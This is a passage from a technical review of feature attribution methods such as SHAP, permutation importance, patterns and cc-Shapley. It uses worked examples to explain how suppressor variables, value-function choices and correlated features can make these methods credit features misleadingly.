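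Shrunk SHAP did much better than out-of-bag SHAP in Loecher's study but worse in Zhu and colleagues'. Leaf size may be part of the reason. Loecher's trees could have leaves of one row, while Zhu and colleagues used minimum sizes between 5 and 20 in their main experiments. If they also did so in this comparison, their forests memorised less and there was less to correct, which would also explain why ordinary SHAP did so much better in their study. In Li and colleagues' simulation, raising the minimum leaf size from 1 to 100 lifted SHAP from 0.55 to 0.68. Permutation importance did poorly there because the signal was so weak that the forest predicted badly, and shuffling even a relevant feature hardly made its predictions worse.

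All three studies drew the relevant features from the ten columns with the fewest distinct values. Ranking columns from the fewest distinct values to the most, without using the target, would therefore give an AUC of about 0.94, higher than any in the table. A correction that went too far and penalised columns for having many values would also score very well. This may have happened with one variant of Loecher's penalised impurity score. It reached 0.92 on the simulation with 50 features, the best of ten scores that Loecher compared, but Loecher had already found that its rankings in the five-feature simulation depended on the number of categories. A fairer test would include relevant features with many values, which a good correction would have to keep near the top.

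## Can a feature be useful to a model yet unrelated to the target?

The gene labels and passenger IDs received credit for accidental patterns that don't carry over to new rows. Suppressors, the noise-cancelling features mentioned in the first section, are also unrelated to the target, but they can improve predictions on new rows however much data the model has.

Suppose the target y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and three sensors are meant to measure it. The first records y + d, where d is normally distributed interference with variance 4. The second records only d. The third records y + e, where e is separate noise with variance 1.

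x₁ = y + d,  x₂ = d,  x₃ = y + e

The model f = x₁ − x₂ equals y on every row. Each feature's attribution is its weight × its value. SHAP gives the same scores if it treats the features as independent, because all three have a mean of zero. Integrated Gradients also gives these scores with a baseline of zero.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with y | 0.45 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy when guessing y from this feature alone | 69% | 50% | 84% |
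| Weight in the model | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Mean absolute attribution | 1.79 | 1.60 | 0 |
| Permutation importance (squared error) | 10 | 8 | 0 |

x₂ ranks far above x₃, although x₂ alone is no better than a coin toss and x₃ is the best single predictor of the three. In the terms of the first section, x₂ is marginally irrelevant but conditionally relevant, and x₃ is the reverse.

x₂ can outrank x₃ even when the model uses x₃. If x₁ contains its own noise, also with variance 1, the best linear model combines both measurements of y, as in f = ½(x₁ − x₂) + ½x₃. The mean absolute attributions are then 0.98 for x₁, 0.80 for x₂ and 0.58 for x₃.

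### From psychology to brain imaging

Psychologists described suppressors long before machine learning. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) cites definitions from 1941 onwards, including Conger's from 1974, and notes that some contradict each other. Under Conger's definition, a suppressor makes another variable more useful when both are in the regression. In the example, the best linear prediction of y from x₁ alone gives x₁ a weight of 0.2, and adding x₂ raises that weight to 1.

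Martin and Haufe's own definition is causal. Both y and d influence x₁, which makes x₁ a "collider". Although y and d are unrelated, they become related once x₁ is known. If x₁ is 3, then d = 2 implies y = 1, and d = 4 implies y = −1.

The problem became prominent in brain imaging, where researchers train linear classifiers to distinguish mental states and often take large weights to show where the relevant activity is. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, gave an example with two measurement channels, only one of which differed between the states. The best classifier gave the other channel twice the weight, which raised the correlation between its output and the true state from 0.83 to 0.92. Similarly, a classifier that subtracts brain activity before a stimulus from activity after it gives weight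 to both periods, though the earlier one can't contain a response to the stimulus.

For a brain-computer interface, they argue, such weights are fine because only accuracy matters. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know which channels contain the signal. For that purpose they convert the weights w into a "pattern":

a = Σₓ w / Var(f) = Cov(x, f) / Var(f)

Here Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the features. The weights describe how to extract the signal from the features, and the pattern describes how strongly the extracted signal appears in each feature. For f = x₁ − x₂, the pattern is (1, 0, 1). It assigns no importance to x₂ but some to x₃, which the model doesn't use.

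The pattern also depends on how well the model cancels the noise. If a penalty on large weights leaves the model at f = x₁ − ½x₂, half the interference remains. The pattern is then proportional to (3, 2, 1), and x₂ again ranks above x₃. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern is only as correct as the model's separation of signal from noise. Replacing f with y in the formula would restore (1, 0, 1), but the scores would then describe the data, not the model.

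### Which methods credit the suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the scores for a more general version of the first two sensors. The noise in x₁ and x₂ has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best linear classifier has weights

w₁ = α,  w₂ = −α c s₁/s₂

where α only scales the weights to a total length of one. Unless c is zero, x₂ gets a non-zero weight, and most methods pass this on.

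| Method | Score of the suppressor x₂ |
|---|---|
| Gradient | w₂ |
| LIME | approximately proportional to w₂ |
| SHAP, treating features as independent | w₂x₂ |
| SHAP, inferring unknown features from known ones | non-zero, and also depends on x₁ |
| Integrated Gradients | non-zero unless x₂ equals its baseline |
| Permutation importance | 2α²c²s₁² |
| Pattern | 0 |
| FIRM (how much the average output varies with the feature) | 0 |

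The pattern and FIRM give x₂ a score of zero partly because they consider one feature at a time. The best model's average output over rows with a given value of x₂ is the same whatever that value is, so x₂ scores zero. SHAP also measures what x₂ adds once x₁ is known, which is a great deal. Wilming and colleagues attribute the zeros to the methods' use of correlations in the data, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the second version of SHAP uses those correlations too.

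An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023), tested this on 100 simulated data sets of 1,000 images, each 8 × 8 pixels. The class signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. Correlated noise covered the whole image. Any importance assigned to the right half was therefore a false positive.

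With the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost perfect, but the AUC for separating signal pixels from the rest levelled off at about 0.6 for LIME and permutation importance. SHAP did moderately well, while patterns and FIRM came close to 1. The benchmark suits patterns particularly well, because it defines the correct pixels by their association with the class, which is what a pattern measures. According to the benchmark paper, the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate and probably differs between fields.

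Keeping only the top few features doesn't reliably exclude suppressors. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues point out that the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. But raw weights depend on the features' units, and SHAP scores are less extreme. In the two-feature problem, the suppressor's mean absolute SHAP score, computed with features treated as independent, can't exceed the informative feature's, because the suppressor cancels at most the noise in that feature. It can still exceed the scores of other informative features, as x₂'s score exceeds x₃'s. This also happened in the image benchmark, where permutation importance was much higher for the upper right corner, which held only the distractor, than for the lower left, which held only the signal.

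In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) replied that false positives are often less serious than the brain-imaging examples suggest. They took recordings from 38 electrodes in the brain of a resting epilepsy patient, split them into trials labeled with two made-up conditions, and added an artificial signal to some electrodes in one condition. Electrodes without the signal rarely reached the top ten, and false positives disappeared when the signal was strong.

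This result is somewhat surprising, because the ratio of the best weights, −c s₁/s₂, doesn't depend on the strength of the signal. A likely explanation is that the study's classifiers penalised large weights. Such a classifier can separate the conditions without cancelling much noise when the signal is strong. The study used one patient's recordings, so it shows that suppressors don't always dominate a ranking, but not how often they do.

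### Is crediting a suppressor an error?

Wilming, Budding and colleagues argue that people who see a feature described as important assume that it is related to the target. They therefore make this a minimum requirement for importance. Haufe and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on formalization, call it the statistical association property:

if feature j has a non-zero score, then xⱼ and y are not independent

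A method can meet this requirement while leaving out features that are related to the target. Even a method that always returned zero would meet it.

The argument for requiring attribution methods to give importance only to features related to the target is that people otherwise draw false conclusions. Suppose a disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of a blood marker for it differs between them. A good model uses sex to correct for that difference. A doctor who sees sex near the top of the ranking may conclude that it is a risk factor or, knowing that it isn't, reject a good model.

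On the opposing view, the ranking is right, because an attribution is supposed to explain the model, and a correct explanation of x₁ − x₂ has to include x₂. If the second sensor broke and always read zero, the accuracy of f would fall from 100% to 69%. Retraining on the other two sensors would raise it only to about 87%. An engineer who relied on the pattern (1, 0, 1) would maintain the third sensor, which has no effect on f, and neglect the second, which f depends on.

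A formal argument also supports this view. Under one of the axioms behind Integrated Gradients, a feature must get a non-zero score if an input differs from the baseline only in that feature and the predictions differ. Suppose an input to f differs from the baseline only in x₂. The predictions differ, so the axiom requires a non-zero score for x₂. The statistical association property forbids one, so no local attribution method can satisfy both.

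Haufe and colleagues' doubt about what it means to "use" a feature applies here. If the interference increases by 1, both x₁ and x₂ increase by 1 and the output stays the same. Across real data, the output of f is statistically independent of x₂. A method credits the suppressor only when it changes x₂ without changing x₁, which creates combinations that the working sensors might never produce.

The dispute therefore depends largely on whether x₂ can change by itself. It can if a sensor fails, someone enters a wrong value, or the model moves to a site where the interference reaches the sensors differently. In those situations, a score of zero would hide a weakness in the model. When both sensors work as they did in training, x₂ never changes the output on its own. The non-zero score correctly describes the function f, but a reader would be wrong to take it as evidence that x₂ is related to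 y.

### Which view suits which use

In debugging, whether x₂ should get credit depends on the bug. Someone who wants to remove unused inputs or find out which sensors could break the model needs x₂ to get credit. Someone looking for a shortcut, such as a watermark that appears mostly on images of one class, needs more information than attributions provide. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a watermark could instead act as a suppressor, and that attributions alone don't show which role it plays. Checking whether the watermark is associated with the class would help distinguish the two.

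The same ambiguity affects audits for discrimination. Suppose a hiring test underestimates one group's ability by a fixed amount, and the model uses group membership to correct the scores. Group membership may then rank high because of this correction. If a regulator had the column deleted, the model would use the uncorrected scores and underestimate the group again. Haufe and colleagues warn that a non-zero weight on a protected attribute isn't enough to tell whether a model is making such a correction or exploiting the attribute to predict job performance.

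The association property is best suited to scientific discovery. A scientist looking for measurements related to y wants x₁ and x₃, and x₂ would be a false lead. For this purpose, it doesn't matter that f ignores x₃.

Advising a person affected by the model's decision raises a further problem. Suppose the sensor readings are x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, so f = 1, and the person wants the opposite classification. The nearest point on the decision boundary, f = 0, has both readings at 2.5, so half of the recommended change is to x₂, which is unrelated to y. This is sound advice for changing the model's decision, if the person can change x₂ separately, but it wouldn't change y. The association property doesn't solve this, because x₁ and x₃ are only measurements of y, and changing them wouldn't affect y either. Advice about real outcomes requires knowledge of their causes. Haufe and colleagues accept that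 the property is necessary but not sufficient for such uses.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues suggest combining the two views by keeping only features that are both related to the target and credited by an ordinary attribution method. In the example, only x₁ remains. This is safe but discards information that each reader needs, which two separate columns would preserve.

| Feature | Does f use it? | Is it associated with y? |
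|---|---|---|
| x₁ | yes | yes |
| x₂ | yes | no |
| x₃ | no | yes |

### Features that matter only in combination

A serious weakness of testing one feature at a time is that it can miss features that are informative only in combination. In the earlier example of two coin tosses, where the target is whether they differ, neither toss can receive credit under the association property, even though the two together determine the target. Martin and Haufe use the product of two tosses to argue that one-at-a-time scores are not enough. (They code the tosses as 0 and 1, so each toss does carry some information, but the argument works with +1 and −1.) Recent methods try to exclude suppressors without losing such combinations.

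Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend patterns to non-linear models. Their method, PatternLocal, fits a linear model around one input, as LIME does. It then measures how each feature varies with the linear model's output across real training rows, giving more weight to rows near the input.

Their example uses the features s₁ + d, s₂ − d and d, where s₁, s₂ and d are independent and normal with mean zero and the target is the sign of s₁s₂. The local weights on these features are proportional to s₂, s₁ and s₁ − s₂ respectively, so the suppressor d usually gets credit. PatternLocal reduces the score of d to zero and keeps the other two features. Each of those two is also independent of the target on its own, so PatternLocal departs from the strict association property to give a more useful answer.

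However, the calculation uses the covariances of the full data set, while the method uses those of a neighbourhood. In a very small neighbourhood, the features vary almost independently, and the pattern becomes proportional to the original weights, including the suppressor's. The neighbourhood therefore has to be wide enough to preserve the correlations between features.

On simulated images, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other attribution methods when the class depended on a combination of shapes or when the shapes moved and rotated. But with moving shapes and correlated noise, simple edge detectors that ignore the model did as well or better. The researchers tuned every method's settings on images for which they knew the right answer, which a user with real data usually can't do.

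Martin and Haufe's own method, cc-Shapley, uses causal knowledge. In their main example, a blood glucose reading G depends on diabetes (Y = 1, with a probability of 15%) and on the carbohydrates C eaten at breakfast:

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated. But if the noise has a standard deviation of 10, a reading of 125 implies a 96% chance of diabetes when C was 20 and less than 0.01% when C was 100, because the large breakfast explains the reading. Shapley values computed from these probabilities therefore give large breakfasts negative scores, as if they protected against diabetes.

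cc-Shapley keeps the averaging over orders but changes how it treats the features already revealed. Ordinary Shapley values of this kind take G as an observation, which carries information about both breakfast and diabetes. cc-Shapley takes G as set from outside, which cuts its link to its causes:

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

The term do(S) means that someone has fixed the features in S at their values. Breakfast now adds nothing, so it scores zero, and its usefulness in correcting the glucose reading counts towards glucose's score. Martin and Haufe prove that any feature with no causal path to the target, apart from paths blocked by colliders, also scores zero.

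The correction also matters for features related to the target. In another simulation, a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes. Its ordinary Shapley values were negative because the model also received the patient's glucose levels as input, whereas its cc-Shapley values were positive.

The method's main limitation is that it requires knowing which variables cause which. Algorithms can sometimes infer this from data, and Martin and Haufe used one successfully on simulated linear systems, but it generally takes expert knowledge. The method also requires fitting two models for every combination of a feature and a set of other features, which quickly becomes impractical. And because it fits new models to estimate relationships with the target, it doesn't describe a particular model that has already been trained. The engineer responsible for f = x₁ − x₂ would still need a different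 score to learn that the model relies on the second sensor.

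## Can exact Shapley values credit a feature that does not affect the prediction?

Most SHAP software estimates Shapley values by sampling, which adds some error. But even exact values, for a model without any accidental patterns, can place an unused feature near the top of the ranking. The cause is the value function v(S) in the Shapley formula. A model can't run with missing inputs, so v(S) has to fill in the features outside S somehow. There are two main rules for this:

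conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X₋S) ]

The conditional value function draws the unknown features, X₋S, from their distribution given the known values. The interventional one draws them from their usual distribution, whatever the known values are. Other common names include "observational" for the first and "marginal" for the second. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) uses "interventional" for a third, causal rule, similar to the one in cc-Shapley.

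### Credit for a feature the model never reads

Suppose f = x₁ + 0.3x₃, and all features are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one. x₁ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₂, which f does not use, and x₃ is independent of both. The best guess of x₁ from x₂ is 0.9x₂, which gives these values:

| Known features | Conditional v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | x₁ | x₁ |
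| x₂ | 0.9x₂ | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ | x₁ | x₁ |

Knowing x₃ as well adds 0.3x₃ to every line. Under the conditional rule, x₂ adds 0.9x₂ if it comes before x₁ and nothing if it comes after. Each happens in half of the orders, so x₂ gets 0.45x₂, and x₁ gets that much less.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Shapley value | x₁ − 0.45x₂ | 0.45x₂ | 0.3x₃ |
| Its mean absolute value | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
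| Interventional Shapley value | x₁ | 0 | 0.3x₃ |
| Its mean absolute value | 0.80 | 0 | 0.24 |

The unused x₂ ranks above x₃, and would at any correlation above 0.6. It can also rank first on a single row. For example, if x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1.2, x₁ gets −0.04 and x₂ gets 0.54, although changing x₂ would not change the prediction. On about 36% of rows, x₂ gets a larger attribution than x₁ in absolute value. More data would not correct this, because these are the exact Shapley values for the whole population.

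The interventional rule always gives a Shapley value of zero to a feature the model does not use. If f does not depend on x₂, adding x₂ to the known features never changes v, so its contribution is zero in every order.

### The cost of the interventional rule

To calculate the interventional v when only x₂ is known, we combine one row's x₂ with values of x₁ from other rows. Just over half of these combinations fall outside the band around x₁ = 0.9x₂ that contains 95% of real rows. *Rational Shapley Values* gives teenage grandmothers as an example of an unrealistic combination. Such combinations do little harm with a simple linear model, but a flexible model may predict anything on inputs unlike its training data.

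The flats from the first section show how bad this can get. Suppose training produced

f = 10 × size + 100 × lift + 1000 × (size − registry size)

The last term is zero for every real flat, so the predictions are perfect. The interventional values for flat D are 20,200 for size, −20,000 for registry size and 50 for lift. They add up to the correct total of 250, but the enormous scores for size and registry size reflect model behaviour that no real flat can trigger. The conditional values are 100, 100 and 50. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Aas, Jullum and Løland raised a similar objection in the context of risk management, arguing that interventional values give implausibly large scores to highly correlated features.

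A rule that uses only realistic inputs can't guarantee that unused features score zero. The functions 10 × size + 100 × lift and 10 × registry size + 100 × lift agree on every real flat, so such a rule must give each feature the same score under both. If unused features always scored zero, registry size would score zero under the first function and size would score zero under the second. Both features would then score zero under both functions, and the scores could not add up to the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* mentions a compromise that computes interventional values over realistic combinations only. By this argument, this compromise must sometimes credit an unused copy.

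The conditional rule is also harder to apply, because it requires a model of how the features depend on one another. With normal distributions, this takes one line of algebra. With 20 features of unknown distribution, each of the roughly one million sets S needs its own estimate of how the remaining features behave.

### True to the model or true to the data

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes this as a debate over "indirect influence". Suppose a lender's model uses an applicant's postcode but not their ethnicity, and the two are correlated. Adler and colleagues consider it an advantage if a method can credit ethnicity here. Merrick and Taly find such credit paradoxical, because the model would make the same decision whatever was written in the ethnicity column. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for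 almost all uses, arguing that conditional values confuse association with causation.

Chen and colleagues, whose loan and gene experiments appear in the first section, think the choice depends on the application, and *Rational Shapley Values* takes a similar position. Someone reconstructing a model's decision boundary may not mind impossible inputs, and a regulator may want to know how a deployed model would handle them. The paper recommends conditional values for explaining a larger system that includes the model, since it seems unfair to fault a model for extrapolating badly.

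Calling conditional values "true to the data" is somewhat generous, because their formula contains the model f but not the target. The attribution of 0.45x₂ therefore means that x₂ helps someone guess the model's output. It is evidence about the target only if the model predicts the target well.

A value function based on prediction error does use the target, but it can also credit features that a good model would ignore. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) uses a chain in which x₁ influences x₂, x₂ influences x₃, and only x₃ influences the target directly. Once x₃ is known, the other two add nothing. Their Shapley values are still 2/6 and 5/6, compared with 11/6 for x₃, because x₁ improves the prediction when it is added before both of the others, and x₂ does when it is added before x₃. *MinShap* replaces the average contribution across orders with the minimum, which gives x₁ and x₂ scores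 of 0 and x₃ a score of 1.

Their proof assumes that if a feature adds nothing to some set of features, it also adds nothing to any larger set. This assumption fails for the two coin tosses from the first section. They are informative only together, so both would get a minimum of zero.

### Features off the decision path

The interventional guarantee applies only to features that f does not use for any input. A decision tree may use a feature for some rows and skip it for others. *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* (Campbell, Roder and colleagues, 2021) describes a tree that first checks x₁, then checks x₂ if x₁ is low or x₃ if x₁ is high. The tree predicts −1 if the second feature it checks is low and +1 if it is high.

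For a row with low x₁, low x₂ and high x₃, the tree predicts −1 without testing x₃. Both rules still give x₃ a positive score, equal to the share of training rows with high x₁ and low x₃. The score is positive because a high x₃ makes +1 more likely when x₁ is unknown.

Campbell and colleagues found that features that do not affect a prediction can still have substantial Shapley values. They trained a forest of 10,000 trees on the activity of 12,770 genes to predict which breast cancer patients would be disease-free after two years. Genes that the forest did not use for a particular patient could have Shapley values about as large as the average gene's.

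Their alternative, called Eject, follows the row's path through the tree, stops at the first check on an unknown feature, and returns the value that the training rows at that point would give. Features off the path therefore always score zero. But in the example, the rows with low x₁ already have the value −1, so x₁ gets all the credit and x₂ gets none, even though a high x₂ would have changed the prediction to +1.

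### A decisive feature with a score of zero

João Marques-Silva and several co-authors have used examples of this kind to argue more generally against SHAP. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) argued that exact Shapley values can rank provably irrelevant features above relevant ones. It examined small yes-or-no functions one by one, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) followed with proofs for any number of features. In a July 2026 talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva still called rigorous explanation with SHAP "a myth".

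In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) work through one of their clearest examples in full, a classifier with three features. *Explainability is Not a Game* presents the classifier as a college's model for predicting how many extracurricular activities each student will take up, based on whether she is an honours student (feature 1), whether she comes from an urban household (feature 2) and what she studies (feature 3).

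| Student | Humanities | Arts | Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not honours, not urban | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Not honours, urban | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Honours, from either kind of household | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The student in question is an urban honours student in the sciences, and the prediction is 1. Her honours status alone guarantees it. All twelve combinations of features are equally likely, which makes the features independent, so the conditional and interventional rules agree:

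| What is known about the student | Expected prediction |
|---|---|
| nothing | 17/12 |
| urban | 5/3 |
| sciences | 1/2 |
| urban and sciences | 1/2 |
| honours, with or without anything else | 1 |

The three features can be revealed in six orders. Honours status lowers the expected prediction by 5/12 in the two orders where it comes first, and by 2/3 in the one where it comes second, after the household. It raises the expected prediction by 1/2 in the other three. The total is −10/12 − 8/12 + 18/12 = 0, so honours status has a Shapley value of exactly zero even though it determines the prediction.

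The household raises the expectation by 1/4 when it comes first and has no effect otherwise, so its average contribution is 0.083. The field of study lowers the expectation by 11/12 in two orders and by 7/6 in one, so its average contribution is −0.5. The ranking by absolute value is therefore field of study, household, honours status, the reverse of what a reader would expect from the table.

### What "irrelevant" means in this argument

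Marques-Silva and his co-authors use a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features S is sufficient if fixing them at their current values v guarantees the prediction:

for every input x, if x_S = v_S, then f(x) = f(v)

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. For the honours student, the only abductive explanation is {honours status}, so household and field of study are irrelevant.

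Equivalently, a feature is relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose change could alter the prediction, meaning a set in which every feature is needed. Changing the student's household or field would never help to alter her prediction. This relevance is functional because it depends only on f, but it concerns one prediction at a time. All three features are still relevant in the global functional sense.

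### Does the example show that SHAP is wrong?

The household and field do change the output for students outside the honours programme. Those students affect the SHAP scores because SHAP explains the gap between one prediction and the average prediction, here 1 − 17/12 = −5/12. Before we know whether the student is in the honours programme, learning that she studies science rules out the predictions of 4 and 7. A non-zero score for the field of study is therefore reasonable when the goal is to explain that gap.

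The difference between the two questions also explains a result that *Explainability is Not a Game* calls inscrutable. Changing the 4 and 7 to 2 and 3 does not change any honours student's prediction, but the scores become 0.28 for honours status, 0.03 for household and −0.22 for field. The average prediction falls from 17/12 to 11/12, so this student is now above average instead of below it.

The zero for honours status is harder to defend. Learning that status alone moves the expected output from 17/12 to 1, which is the whole gap between the average output and this prediction. It scores zero only because its positive and negative contributions cancel across the orders in which features can be revealed. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) quotes an earlier claim that Shapley values reflect any effect a feature has on a classifier's output, which this example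 disproves. It also quotes the weaker claim that a feature without influence gets zero, which holds provided "influence" means changing the expected output for some set of known features.

The contributions cancel exactly only if exactly a third of students study arts. If the share is a instead, honours status scores (1 − 3a)/2 and field of study scores −1.5a. Field of study still outranks honours status in absolute value whenever a is above one sixth, so the misleading order depends much less on the exact share than the cancellation does.

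The result also depends on treating the classifier's output as a number. We could instead ask why the prediction is 1 rather than something else, by applying SHAP to an output that equals 1 when the classifier predicts 1 and 0 otherwise. Honours status then scores 0.5 and the other features score 0, which agrees with the logical definition. SHAP scores for classifiers often explain the probability of a class, which is closer to this question.

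That change doesn't remove every disagreement. Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has either a high income or a guarantor. Half of all applicants have a high income, and half have a guarantor, independently of income. For an applicant with a high income and no guarantor, the income guarantees approval, so the missing guarantor is logically irrelevant. SHAP gives it −0.125, against 0.375 for income. The negative score makes sense as a sign that lacking a guarantor rules out one of the two ways to be approved, but it would be misleading to conclude that it hurt this applicant.

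Something similar happens in a published decision tree for medical diagnosis that Huang and Marques-Silva analysed. For one patient, age together with either place of residence or the absence of vomiting guarantees the prediction. The absence of petechiae (small spots on the skin) is logically irrelevant for this patient, but its score of −0.143 is larger in magnitude than the 0.045 that residence and vomiting each receive. For some other patients, the presence of petechiae is enough to guarantee the same prediction, so the absence of petechiae has the same role as the missing guarantor.

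An irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one in 151 of the 768 possible inputs to this tree, or 19.7%. In a second tree, which classifies fruit as ripe or unripe, this happened in 82 of 486. Both counts weight every combination of feature values equally, so they don't measure how often this would happen for real patients.

Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the reply that SHAP and logical relevance measure different things. They say they can't see any meaning the scores could have that wouldn't mislead decision-makers. The loan example suggests one such meaning, which is the effect of each fact on the output we expect from the model. But a person who reads a SHAP chart as a list of the features that determined this prediction will sometimes be wrong, even when the values are exact.

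### Regression and smooth models

The problem also occurs in regression models. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives a family of examples with two features that each equal 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, the output is 1 − 6α for x₂ = 0 and 1 + 2α for x₂ = 1. When both features equal 1, x₁ guarantees the output but has a Shapley value of zero, while the irrelevant x₂ has a Shapley value of α. Since α can be any number other than zero, the misleading value can be as large as we like. As before, x₂ affects the output elsewhere, by 8α when x₁ = 0.

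Létoffé and colleagues also describe models with continuous features. One is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning its output can change only so fast as the inputs change. The decisive feature still scores zero, while the other gets a nonzero score. Continuity does not prevent this because SHAP averages over the whole range of inputs, and a continuous function can behave very differently far from the input being explained.

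### Corrected scores and their limits

There are few published rebuttals of the argument. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which is mainly about explaining answers to database queries, acknowledges doubts about SHAP's guarantees and suggests replacing SHAP with other measures derived from the Shapley value.

Marques-Silva and colleagues likewise keep the Shapley formula and change only the value function:

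v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise

The honours student's status now scores 1 and the other features score zero. In general, a feature scores zero exactly when it is logically irrelevant. Renumbering the classes, such as replacing 4 and 7 with 2 and 3, does not change the scores. For f = x₁ + 0.3x₃, the unused x₂ also scores zero.

However, x₁ and x₃ both score 0.5, because both values must be fixed to guarantee the output. They would still tie if the weight of x₃ were 0.003. The corrected scores measure how often fixing a feature, after others are already fixed, is enough to guarantee the output, not how much the feature changes the output.

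For regression, the analyst can set a tolerance δ and treat outputs within δ of the original as unchanged. The results can depend heavily on δ. For example, under the original formula for the flats (10 × size + 100 × lift), size and lift both score 0.5 for flat D if δ is €99. If δ is €100, size alone is sufficient, so it scores 1 and lift scores zero.

Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP's rankings on eleven data sets with those of nuSHAP, a program that estimates the corrected scores. They used rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, and gave most weight to the top three features. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 for a small data set about irises to 0.00 for images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the two methods have essentially no correlation, which seems too strong given the result for irises. Low agreement also doesn't show which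 ranking is better, since the methods measure different things.

Checking sufficiency is hard for complex models because it involves every possible input. In such cases nuSHAP checks only a sample, which may come from the model's training data. This can bring back the problem of columns with many values. In the *Titanic* data, each passenger ID occurs once, so only one row in the sample matches it. The ID alone therefore passes the test as sufficient for every passenger's prediction, and nuSHAP would credit it even if the model ignored it.

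## Why do rankings change when features are correlated or the analysis is rerun?

Repeating the calculation for the honours student always gives the same three scores, but rankings from real data are less repeatable. A new random seed, a retrained model or a fresh sample of rows can change which feature comes first, especially when features are correlated. Correlation also causes errors that are much the same in every run, including one in permutation importance.

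### Shuffling creates rows that don't exist

Like the interventional rule for Shapley values, permutation importance can create unrealistic rows. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column makes men as likely as women to be marked pregnant. Hooker and Mentch (2019) argue in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives* that such rows distort the scores because the model has to extrapolate beyond its training data.

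In their simplest example, the target is y = x₁ plus a little noise. x₂ has no influence on y but has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁, and both features range from 0 to 1. Suppose a random forest is trained on 200 such rows, and shuffling x₂ changes a row from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9). The true function still gives 0.1, but the forest has no training rows near the new point, so each tree uses the leaf that covers that empty corner. In some trees that leaf contains training rows with a low x₁ and therefore a low y, while in others it contains rows with a high x₂, which also have a high x₁ and therefore a high y. If half the trees do each, the forest predicts about 0.5, the error rises, and x₂ receives a higher importance score.

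The forest uses x₂ because x₂ predicts y nearly as well as x₁, and each split in a forest is usually chosen from a random subset of the features. The score therefore correctly reflects the forest's use of x₂, but much of it comes from a region with no real rows.

A larger simulation had ten features, and the target was a weighted sum of them. The first five had a coefficient of 1, and only x₁ and x₂ were correlated, again at 0.9. Random forests and neural networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above the other three, and often above x₉, which had a coefficient of 1.2. A fitted linear model kept the correct order. Its expected permutation importance under squared error is

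2β² · Var(xⱼ)

where β is the coefficient, so correlation plays no part. The inflation requires both correlated features and a flexible model.

These ranks are averages over repeated simulations, so they don't come from one unlucky run. In a variant where x₁ and x₂ had smaller coefficients than x₃, x₄ and x₅, more data removed the inflation when the correlation was weak, but some inflation remained even with 5,000 rows when it was strong.

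Neural networks' predictions in the empty corners vary widely from one network to the next. This variation raises the importance even if the predictions are right on average, because a prediction that deviates from the truth by a random amount with standard deviation s adds s² to the expected squared error. Averaging the importance over many networks therefore gives s² rather than zero.

Forests also favour correlated features during training, as Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) showed in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*. In their simulation, four features with mutual correlations of 0.9 had coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0, and four independent features had coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and 0. A tree's first split depends on how strongly each feature alone is associated with the target. The fourth correlated feature has a coefficient of zero, but its covariance with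 the target is 0.9 × (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8. An independent feature with a coefficient of −5 has a covariance of only −5. When several features were available for the first split, trees used the fourth correlated feature more often than the independent features with nonzero coefficients. Later splits reduced this preference but didn't remove it.

### Conditional permutation

As a remedy, Strobl and colleagues propose shuffling a feature only among rows with similar values of the other features, using the forest's own splits to define the groups. In their example, surgical complications and deaths are correlated across hospitals because some hospitals treat sicker patients. Among hospitals with similarly ill patients, the correlation disappears, so shuffling complication rates within such a group should do little harm to predictions of mortality.

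This keeps the shuffled rows realistic, but it also changes the question. For a linear model, Hooker and Mentch show that the expected conditional importance is

2β² · Var(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ)

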